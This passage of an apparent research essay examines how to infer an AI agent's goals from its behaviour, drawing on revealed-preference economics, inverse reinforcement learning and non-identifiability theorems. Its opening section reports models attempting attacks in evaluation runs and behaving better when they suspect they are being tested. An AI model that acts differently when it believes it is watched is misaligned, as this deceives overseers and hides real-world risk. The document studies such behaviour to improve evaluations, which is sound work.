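Two kinds of suspicion can distort these results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted delivery is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left this model out of the main replay results. A model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while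 the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

Suppose a hypothetical model attacks in 30% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, it will attack in 6% of runs overall. A model that attacks 6% of the time whatever it suspects would get the same score, but the first model would be five times as likely to attack in a real situation that it recognized as real.

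Based on a rough calculation, suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Anthropic uses information from inside the network to score how often its models recognize a test and let this affect a choice. In its own audits, the scores were 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Suppose that Mythos 5.1 had recognized 35% of AISI's scenarios as tests, behaved perfectly in those and otherwise acted like Mythos 5. It would have attempted delivery in 0.65 × 60% = 39% of runs, far more than the 0.3% AISI observed. For suspicion alone to reduce the rate to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognize 99.5% of the scenarios. This is possible, because AISI's scenarios may be easier to recognize than Anthropic's audits.

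An experimenter could start by comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't, but the more obviously artificial scenarios may also differ in how tempting or difficult the attack is. A better test would change only the suspicion, which an experimenter with access to the network could do by suppressing the activations that represent being tested, replaying the same scenario, and checking that the model remains competent. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its models recognize tests but says almost nothing about how this changes their behavior.

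Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its situation is simulated, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. They add that OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work. Good behavior is weaker evidence of alignment when the model suspects a test.

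## Inferring preferences when the chooser's options are limited

An experimenter can see what a mouse in a maze or a language model in a replayed episode chose, but not which alternatives it considered. Economists have the same problem with shoppers, and they have worked out fairly precisely what a choice reveals about someone who may have missed some of the options.

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

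Paul Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference*, from 1938, infers what people want from what they choose. If someone chooses x when y is also available, the choice reveals that the person prefers x to y. This holds only if y was in the person's feasible set, so that the person could have noticed and taken it. A shopper who takes tea without seeing the coffee behind it hasn't revealed a preference for tea. (Many economists use "feasible set" for everything on offer. Here that is the *menu*.)

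The *weak axiom of revealed preference* tests whether someone's choices are consistent. Under the axiom, someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Formally, let c(S) be the option someone chooses from menu S. If c(S) = x and S also contains y, then c(T) ≠ y for every menu T that contains x. The standard theory treats a violation as irrational.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a pattern of choices that violates the axiom but has a harmless explanation. The example below applies this pattern to an imaginary agent in mazes that contain a coin, a gem and a key.

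| Objects in the maze | Agent takes | Feasible set if it ranks coin, gem, key | Feasible set if it ranks key, coin, gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, gem, key | Coin | Coin, gem, key | Coin, gem |
| Coin, gem | Coin | Coin, gem | Coin, gem |
| Gem, key | Gem | Gem, key | Gem |
| Coin, key | Key | Key | Coin, key |

When both the coin and the key were present, the agent took the coin in an earlier maze but the key in the last one. This reversal disappears if the coin wasn't in the agent's feasible set in the last maze, perhaps because the agent couldn't see it in a shrunken image or because it lay on a ledge too high to reach. Taking the key would then be no evidence of how much the agent likes the coin, and an agent that likes coins best, then gems, then keys would make all four choices.

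Another explanation is that the agent likes keys best but missed the key in the first and third mazes. The key's rank differs between the two explanations, but the coin ranks above the gem in both. That ranking of coin over gem follows only if there is some limit on what the agent can miss, because otherwise one could always claim that it noticed only the object it took.

### What a reversal reveals

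Masatlioglu and colleagues set such a limit with a single condition. Let Γ(S) be the part of menu S that the chooser pays attention to. Γ is an *attention filter* if

Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x ∉ Γ(S)

Here S \ x is the menu without x. The condition means that removing an option the chooser hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. A shopper who looks only at the three cheapest products meets this condition, because removing a more expensive one leaves the same three.

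Now suppose the chooser takes x from a menu, but takes something else once y is gone. The inference has three steps:

1. The chooser's preferences are the same and x is still on the menu, so the chooser must be paying attention to a different set of options.
2. Removing an unnoticed option wouldn't have changed that set, so the chooser had noticed y.
3. The chooser took x after noticing y, and therefore prefers x to y.

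In the mazes, removing the gem from the set of three changes the agent's choice from the coin to the key. The agent must therefore have noticed the gem and preferred the coin. If choices show that an agent prefers x to y and y to z, then it also prefers x to z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that this method finds every preference that the choices reveal under their condition.

The method can show that the obvious interpretation of someone's choices is wrong. In one example, a supermarket sells four products, x, y, z and t, and has room for two in each aisle. A customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but visits only the first aisle. The shop always puts y and z there when it has them, and puts x there only when y has sold out. The customer therefore never buys x while y is in stock, and buys y when the shop has only x and y, which looks like a preference for y over x.

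With all four products in stock, the customer buys z. When y sells out, x moves to the first aisle and the customer buys x. When z sells out too, t takes its place and the customer buys t. The first switch shows that the customer prefers z to y, and the second shows that the customer prefers x to z. Together they correctly imply that the customer prefers x to y.

The condition fits limits on attention better than limits on physical ability. Suppose a locked chest blocks the corridor to a gem, and an agent that can't open the chest takes a key instead. If the experimenter removes the chest, the agent takes the gem. The three steps would then imply that the agent prefers the key to the chest, when it may have wanted the chest most of all. Anyone who removes an object from a maze should therefore check that the removal doesn't change which other objects the agent can reach.

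Allowing for limited attention makes the conclusions much weaker than Samuelson's. If the choices satisfy the weak axiom, they reveal nothing about preferences, because the chooser may have considered everything and followed a fixed ranking, or may have noticed only the options it took. Tests with two objects, like Brown and Young's, can't produce the reversal the method needs, because removing the object the agent didn't take leaves only the one it did. The method therefore requires at least three objects in the maze.

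Masatlioglu and colleagues also suggest using other evidence of attention, such as eye-tracking. If the experimenter knows that the chooser noticed y, then choosing x reveals a preference for x over y without any reversal. For a trained agent, a positive control for perception can show that it noticed y. Under the stronger assumption that the chooser always considers at least two options, its choices between pairs reveal its whole ranking.

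### Estimating preferences and hidden options together

Economists often have much less to work with than a complete set of choices from known menus. Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, quote a complaint that Charles Manski made in 1977, that surveys often record what a person chose but not the inferior options the person could have had. Models that follow Manski include the hidden options explicitly:

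P(j) = Σ_C π(C) × P(j | C)

The probability that someone chooses option j, P(j), is the sum of π(C) × P(j | C) over every possible feasible set C that contains j. Here π(C) is the probability that the person has feasible set C, and P(j | C) is the probability that they choose j from it. If 30% of people choose j, it may be that everyone noticed it and 30% preferred it, or that only 30% noticed it and all of them preferred it.

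Knowing how often each menu was offered and how often each option was chosen overall may not be enough to find out what people chose from each menu. In an example from Azrieli and Rehbeck, each pair of three options, a, b and c, is offered a third of the time. If people choose a over b, b over c and c over a, they choose each option a third of the time. If they make the opposite choice from every pair, the totals are the same. An experimenter who reports only how often an agent took each object across a mixed set of mazes leaves out the information needed to distinguish these two cases.

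Price changes can help separate attention from preference. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, start from a symmetry in standard models of choice. If buyers consider every product, a $1 rise in the price of A increases B's share of sales by as much as a $1 rise in the price of B increases A's share. The symmetry can fail if a price also affects which products buyers consider.

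One of their models describes people who keep their current insurance plan without looking at others unless something prompts them to. Let μ be the probability that a person looks, p₀ the price of the current plan, s₀ its market share, and p_j and s_j the price and share of a rival plan j. Then

∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (1 / s_j) × (∂s_j / ∂p₀ − ∂s₀ / ∂p_j)

In a made-up example, the rival plan has a 10% share. Raising the current plan's price by $1 adds 0.5 percentage points to the rival's share, but raising the rival's price by $1 adds only 0.2 points to the current plan's share. The 0.3-point difference is 3% of the rival's share, so the $1 rise in the current plan's price makes people about 3% more likely to look at other plans.

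This method can't detect inattention that doesn't depend on price. Inferring the level of attention from changes in it requires a further assumption, for instance that everyone looks at the alternatives once their current plan becomes expensive enough.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. A computer showed each student a random selection from ten goods, at random prices, and was more likely to show a good when its price was high. The researchers then estimated how strongly higher prices discouraged the students from choosing a good, with more negative numbers meaning a stronger effect.

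| Method | Estimated effect of price |
|---|---|
| Uses the goods each student actually saw | −0.173 |
| Assumes that every student saw all ten goods | −0.054 |
| Estimates the hidden selections by maximum likelihood | −0.196 |
| Estimates the hidden selections by matching simulated choices to real ones | −0.157 |

Assuming that the students saw everything reduced the estimated effect of price to less than a third of the benchmark. Expensive goods were on the screen more often, so students bought them more often and seemed not to mind the price. Similarly, an agent may seem to like gems because they are easier to see than lines. The two methods that estimated the hidden selections came much closer to the benchmark, but the computer had selected the goods by the same kind of rule that the model assumes. So the experiment doesn't show how well the model works when people overlook things in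 some other way.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also applied their approach to Medicare drug plans, where more than 90% of people stay in the same plan. These people may find it hard to get used to a new plan, or they may not be considering other plans. Moving people automatically to a cheaper plan, with the right to opt out, would help separate the two explanations, because people who find the change hard should opt out and people who aren't considering other plans should stay in the new one. The researchers didn't run this experiment, but they estimate from existing choices that automatic switching would bring large benefits if limited to people who would save at least $300.

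Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, rely instead on something that changes the value of the options but is unrelated to people's preferences, such as a base price that differs between households. They also assume that as people's aversion to risk increases, their preference between any two insurance policies switches at most once, from the riskier policy to the safer one. With enough variation in price, they can then recover how risk aversion varies among households, for almost any rule about which policies people overlook.

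Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume much less about attention, so they can narrow down people's preferences but not determine them exactly. Their basic model assumes only that each person considers at least some minimum number of options. If there are five options and everyone considers at least four, each person must choose their best or second-best option. If people may consider as few as two, they could choose any option except their worst.

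More than three in four households in their car insurance data made choices that make sense only if they considered fewer deductibles than the insurer offered. (A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays.) The choices fit a low average aversion to risk. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, who also included home insurance, found strong aversion on average. Part of this gap may come from the studies' different assumptions about which options households considered, though the studies also differ in other ways.

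*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that the same hidden trait may affect both what people prefer and which options they have. For example, a household that is short of cash may dislike risk and also be unable to afford some policies. Training can similarly affect both an agent's preferences and its abilities. If only red objects earned rewards, the agent may have learned to detect and pursue red objects, but neither to detect nor to pursue blue ones. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's main model assumes that the unobserved causes of attention and preference are unrelated, which would be a risky assumption for such an agent.

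### Inferring rewards from a series of actions

An agent in a maze makes a series of choices, and each move affects which ones come next. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from this kind of behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with introducing the problem. Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

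(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each situation. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between situations, P_π when the agent follows its policy and P_a when it takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and a reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. The inequalities mean that the agent could never do better by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Infinitely many reward functions generally satisfy them.

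Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity:

- **Representational unidentifiability.** Some reward functions lead to the same behavior in every environment. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes only the scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere makes all behavior optimal, so no behavior can rule it out.
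- **Experimental unidentifiability.** Two reward functions call for the same behavior in the environments tested so far, but for different behavior in some other environment.

No experiment can remove the first kind, which Amin and Singh consider superficial. That is fair for a change of scale. But an agent whose reward is the same everywhere has no particular goal, and someone trying to explain a failure may want to know whether the agent has one.

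An experimenter who chooses the environments can reduce the second kind of ambiguity, and sometimes eliminate it. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work had used a single fixed environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value another square, y, that lies on the way. Amin and Singh propose moving the walls so that x is far away and y is near.

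In an example with made-up numbers, reaching either a coin or a gem ends the episode, and each step reduces the value of a reward by 20%. The coin is worth 10 under each of two reward functions, but the gem is worth nothing under the first and 4 under the second.

| Maze | Value of going to the coin | Value of going to the gem, if it is worth 4 | If the gem is worth 0 | If the gem is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
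| Coin 3 steps away, gem 2 steps | 5.12 | 2.56 | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Coin 8 steps away, gem 2 steps | 1.68 | 2.56 | Takes the coin | Takes the gem |

Only the second maze separates the two reward functions. An optimal agent that takes the gem there must value it at 2.62 or more.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment needs very few tests. The procedure is:

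1. Divide the squares into pairs and let the agent choose between the two squares in each pair. Keep the winners, pair them up again, and repeat until only the best square remains.
2. Find the worst square in the same way.
3. For every other square, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best square and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where the square's value lies between the two extremes.

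Each environment can test many squares at once and halves the remaining possibilities. For 100 squares, seven environments are enough to find the best square, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to estimate the value of every other square to within 1% of the range between the worst and the best.

Real experimenters can't offer such gambles in every square, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 points for at least one square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, it averaged 0.97 at best.

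### Changing ability and options separately

All these results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Amin and Singh's simulated agent did so by design, but a trained agent may not. Suppose that an agent values the coin at 10 and the gem at only 1, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to walk eight steps. Going to the distant coin is then worth 0.3 × 1.68 = 0.50 to it, while going to the nearby gem is worth 0.64. It sensibly takes the gem, and an experimenter who assumes perfect skill concludes that it values the gem at 2.62 or more. (Inference gets harder still when nobody knows how far the agent falls short of optimal behavior.)

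The maze that separated the two reward functions also made the coin harder to reach, so it changed two things at once. A better plan is to change the available objects and the agent's ability to reach them separately. For example, if an agent takes a gem from the ground and leaves a coin on a high ledge, the experimenter can add steps up to the ledge, remove the gem, or do both.

| Why the agent took the gem | Steps added | Gem removed | Both changes |
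|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the gem, could have reached the coin | Gem | Coin | Coin |
| Prefers the coin, couldn't reach it | Coin | Nothing | Coin |
| Prefers the gem, and couldn't have reached the coin | Gem | Nothing | Coin |
| Prefers the coin, but not enough to justify the jump | Coin | Coin | Coin |

An experimenter who made both changes at once would see the agent take the coin in all four cases and learn almost nothing about why it hadn't before. Making each change separately gives a different pair of results for each explanation. With a language model, the experimenter could supply a missing fact while leaving a forbidden shortcut available, then remove the shortcut while leaving the fact out.

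Making both changes is still useful as a positive control, but an agent that leaves the coin even then may not want it or may not notice it.

Removing the gem may also change what the agent notices. Masatlioglu and colleagues' condition covers only the removal of unnoticed options, and the agent had noticed the gem. The agent might notice the coin only once the gem is gone. If so, taking the coin wouldn't show that the agent had passed it up before. The experimenter can reduce this risk by replacing the gem with an equally conspicuous object that the agent is known not to want.

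## Why many pairs of goal and skill fit the same behavior

To infer what an agent wants from what it does, an experimenter has to assume something about its skill. Amin and Singh assumed that agents act optimally, and the economists limited what a shopper could overlook. Without such an assumption, every goal is compatible with everything the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine might infer human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent.

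### The theorem and a proof for two actions

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, which represents what the agent wants. The *planner* p is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and all of its errors. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest total score. A planner that can't detect coins returns the same policy whether coins are worth a lot or nothing. The agent's policy π is then

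π = p(R)

and a pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if this equation holds. The observer knows π completely and wants to find p and R. The theorem has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

So no behavior can rule out a goal, and behavior rules out a planner only if that planner could never have produced it.

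To prove this for an agent with two actions, suppose an agent in a corridor with a door at each end always goes left. Let R be any reward function, and let p be the planner that goes left whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) is "go left", which proves the first part. For the second part, take any planner that can produce "go left". It must do so for at least one reward function, so we can choose that one as R. The same proof works for an agent with a million situations, using a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

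Planners that ignore the reward make the proof easy, but they aren't the only ones that fit.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Goes left |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Goes left |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | Goes left |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | Goes left |

The top row describes an agent that perfectly maximizes R, and the row below it describes one that perfectly minimizes −R. The agent whose reward is always zero has no goal and goes left by reflex. The agent in the bottom row has the goal of reaching the right-hand door but can't get there, which is an extreme version of the skill hypothesis.

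An observer who sees the agent go left learns little about its goal. The left door may be worth more to the agent, the right door may be worth more, or they may be worth the same. A planner picks an action for each of these three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of goal and planner. Seeing the agent go left rules out 12 pairs. In the remaining 12, the agent prefers the left door in four, prefers the right door in four, and is indifferent in four. If all 24 pairs were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the agent prefers the left door is one third both before and after the observation.

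### Why more environments don't help

A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, including those nobody has tried. The theorem assumes the observer knows the whole policy, which is more data than any experimenter could collect. Whatever the agent does in a new environment, every goal can be paired with some planner that would produce the same behavior.

Tests can rule out particular pairs of goal and skill. If the CoinRun agent ignores a coin beside a copied wall, it can't both want the coin and recognize coins beside any such wall. But it might still want the coin and recognize coins only beside the original wall, or only at the right-hand end of the level. Each test rules out some accounts of the agent's skill and leaves others that are compatible with the same goal, so the experimenter can reject "wants the coin" only by judging the remaining accounts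 too far-fetched.

In the earlier example of a coin and a gem, one maze couldn't show whether the gem was worth 0 or 4 to the agent, but a second maze could, because the planner was known to be perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann present their ambiguity as a further kind, which arises when the agent may be making mistakes. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions designed experiments need to identify a goal: the agent must see everything relevant, maximize its utility and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

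Even when the planner is known, an experimenter may never finish identifying the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and how wanting to win a tennis match differs from wanting to win it by a certain margin. Putting bread in the maze would help test whether the mouse wants cheese or just wants to stop being hungry. But one can always add another detail to the goal, and each may need its own test.

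### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An agent that wants the right-hand door and always goes left seems contrived, so one might hope to solve the problem by choosing the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this fails too. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The argument has three steps:

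1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can write down a planner that always returns it, together with a reward of zero everywhere. This takes only a few more instructions, so this pair is at most slightly more complex than the policy.
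3. The pair that wants nothing is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each conversion takes 100 bits. Every compatible pair is then at least 999,900 bits long, and the pair with an empty goal needs at most 1,000,100. The same reasoning applies to a perfect maximizer whose reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

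Simplicity also does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds very little to the program. An agent that competently seeks coins is therefore about as simple as one that wants to avoid coins but always chooses the worst actions for doing so.

These results show that the odd pairs are close to the simplest. They don't show that the realistic pair is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account has to state how much of each person's price was a mistake, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such judgments, so the answers must contain information that isn't in the behavior. The argument is convincing when applied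 to people but less so for a simple agent. The shortest description of a program that walks to a coin may well be "takes the shortest path to the coin", in which case the realistic pair is about as simple as the odd ones.

Two pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ greatly in probability. If every extra bit halves a pair's prior probability and the two sign changes add ten bits, the coin seeker is 1,024 times as probable a priori as the hopeless coin avoider. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any pair, one could invent a language in which its description is extremely short.

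They also tried other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the extreme pairs, but someone could then combine two of them, using a planner that ignores the reward in half the situations and follows a reward tailored to the policy in the rest.

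### Davidson and Lewis on beliefs and desires

Philosophers had already noticed this problem in explaining human behavior. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man, Karl, and asks how those facts determine what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis solves for all three together, subject to constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires have to give him good reasons for what he does. They should also be roughly those we would have had in his place, including any mistakes his evidence would have led us to make.

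This second constraint is a version of the principle of charity, which Donald Davidson also used. Davidson looked for an interpretation that makes a speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, attributing beliefs correctly requires norms of coherence and rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly call the extra assumptions *normative* because the assumptions express beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want.

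*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) defends Lewis against the complaint that people are less rational than his theory requires. Lewis required only that people be close enough to rational, which leaves room for error. This requirement seems to rule out an agent that always does what it considers worst. But it doesn't specify how much error to allow, and whether we explain behavior by a wrong goal or a missing skill often depends on that.

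### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

A known goal and a perfect planner may still not be enough to predict what an agent will do somewhere new, because the agent's beliefs matter too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict under four assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what.
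- In the training environment, the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision. They call such an agent *grounded*.
- The agent always takes the decision that its model rates best.
- The observer can see the results, including how well they score.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can observe directly, and their blood pressure is at level 0 or 1.

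| Patient type | Blood pressure level | After treatment 0 | After treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | 0 | Well | Ill |
| 4 | 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill | Ill |

Treatment 1 makes 60% of patients well and treatment 0 makes 40% well, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug, which sets blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

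Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1. Treatment 1 makes both types well and treatment 0 only one of them, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The other 60% of patients were never at level 1 in training, so the AI may believe that at level 1 treatment 1 would help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. This could raise or lower the advantage by as much as 0.6, so the AI may believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

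Since this range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 makes 80% of patients well and treatment 0 makes 20% well. In the other, treatment 1 makes 40% well and treatment 0 makes 80% well. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

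Different training data can make the AI's choice predictable. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 in training, with the same pattern of results, the advantage would be between 0.35 and 0.55, and the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. Observing the AI in more environments also narrows the range, which it does not do in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of training data rules out either choice.

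A proxy goal widens the range. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. The advantage then lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the official measure, the advantage could be anything from −1 to 1. To predict the AI's behavior, the observer therefore needs some limit on how far its goal can differ from the intended one, and the theorem shows that the observer can't get that limit from behavior alone.

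### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far a small mistake about the planner can distort the inferred reward. They prove that even a tiny error about how much the agent discounts later rewards can lead to a completely different reward function. This holds under the usual assumptions about the planner, which are that the agent acts optimally or that it is more likely to take better actions.

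A version of their example with made-up numbers shows how. An agent can go straight to its destination for 1 point, or stop on the way. The stop earns 900 points, but the next step loses 1,000. If the agent values each reward 11% less for every step of delay, the detour is worth 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10 points, so the agent takes it. An observer who assumes 10% calculates 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, which is less than 1, and expects an agent with these rewards to go straight there. When the agent takes the detour, the observer rejects the true reward function.

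Few agents will have rewards like these. The theorems concern the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the trouble. Some mistakes are also harmless. In the standard models of a noisy agent, misjudging how random the agent is doesn't change the inferred order of its preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments from 2021 in which assuming the wrong planner caused large errors, which shrank as the model of the planner improved. A rough idea of an agent's skill may therefore be useful, but it doesn't guarantee a roughly correct idea of its goal.

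### Assuming what the agent finds hard

One way around the theorem is to assume that certain tasks are equally hard for the agent. Suppose the corridor agent goes right in a second corridor. This suggests that it can also go right in the first, but only if going right is as easy there as in the second. Without that assumption, the theorem doesn't rule out a planner that can go right in one corridor but not the other.

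Most of the tests rely on assumptions like this. Experimenters who offer an agent a choice between two objects assume it can reach both, and those who use a positive control assume that a skill shown in one level is available in the next. These assumptions are usually reasonable, since the agent uses the same weights in both levels and the same moves have the same effects. But they can fail unexpectedly, as when shrinking the maze images made the red line disappear more often than the gem. An experimenter can test any one of these assumptions, but that test will rely on another assumption.

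An experimenter could also study the planner on tasks where the goal is known, then use the results to infer goals on other tasks. This assumes the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of tasks. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 study using this two-step approach to learn the planner and the reward ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Looking at the agent's workings and history

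The theorem covers only what the agent does, so evidence about how it chooses its actions may distinguish pairs that fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

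If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she has. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below 50%, she is pursuing Bob. But this works only if the number labeled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. Activation interventions on a neural network raise the same difficulty, since the mouse's internal record of the cheese's location might be part of its goal or might only register where it sees the cheese.

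Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence about agents because the networks only sorted data points into classes. Failing to read a goal from raw weights also doesn't show that interventions would fail, since editing a single activation was enough to redirect the mouse.

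Training history can also make some pairs implausible. Training that rewards an agent for reaching coins is unlikely to produce one that aims to avoid coins but always fails, because the errors in its goal and its planner would have to cancel exactly. History is less useful for choosing between "wants the coin" and "wants to go right", since the original CoinRun training rewarded both equally.

In the 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as though nobody else were like Karl, the person being interpreted. For trained agents, this suggests looking at other agents trained the same way. But agents that differed only in their random seed sometimes made opposite choices between a gem and a line, so the group can be a poor guide to an individual agent.

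### Whether the difference matters

A skeptic can reply that if two pairs of goal and skill predict the same behavior in every environment, it makes no difference which one is right. In a related argument, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well, and that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits the system, not an objective property of it.

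If a policy is frozen, both pairs of goal and skill predict the same action in every situation, so a developer who will only ever run that policy can use either. Some pairs may differ only in wording. For example, "maximizes R" and "minimizes −R" can describe the same network, just as a debt of $5 is a balance of −$5.

But two pairs that produce the same policy, so that p₁(R₁) = p₂(R₂), can produce different policies once developers improve the agents. If an improvement replaces both planners with a better one, p′, then p′(R₁) need not equal p′(R₂). If someone gives the four corridor agents a perfect planner, the agent that valued the left door at 1 and the right at 0 still goes left. The agent that valued the left door at −1 and the agent whose goal was the right door now go right. The agent with no goal has no reason to go either way.

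The same could happen in CoinRun. An agent might run past the coin in every level anyone could build, either because it wants coins but can't detect them or because it only wants to go right. If its developers give it better vision, it will start to collect coins in the first case and become better at running past them in the second.

Another of Skalse and Abate's examples shows that two agents can behave identically and still want opposite things. An agent on a grid slips as it moves, so that when it tries to go right it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. It slips in the same way in the other directions. Here are two sets of rewards, with numbers chosen to fit their description:

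| Actual move | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns 1 point on average with either set of rewards, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 are both 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so an agent with either set will try to go right. Once the agents stop slipping, an agent with rewards A keeps going right and an agent with rewards B goes left.

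Skalse and Abate attribute the agent's slipping to the environment, so moving the agent to firm ground would reveal the difference. But if the agent slips because it is clumsy, it will slip on any ground, and the difference won't appear until someone corrects its clumsiness.

Retraining causes a similar problem, because it acts on the weights, and networks that behave alike can have different weights. For example, the models that had unlearned a skill relearned it much faster than the networks trained to imitate them. A developer who plans an upgrade can try it on a copy of the agent first, which is a good precaution but tests only that upgrade. Better vision might not change the behavior of an agent that also plans badly, and the agent's goal would then show only after a later upgrade improved its planning.
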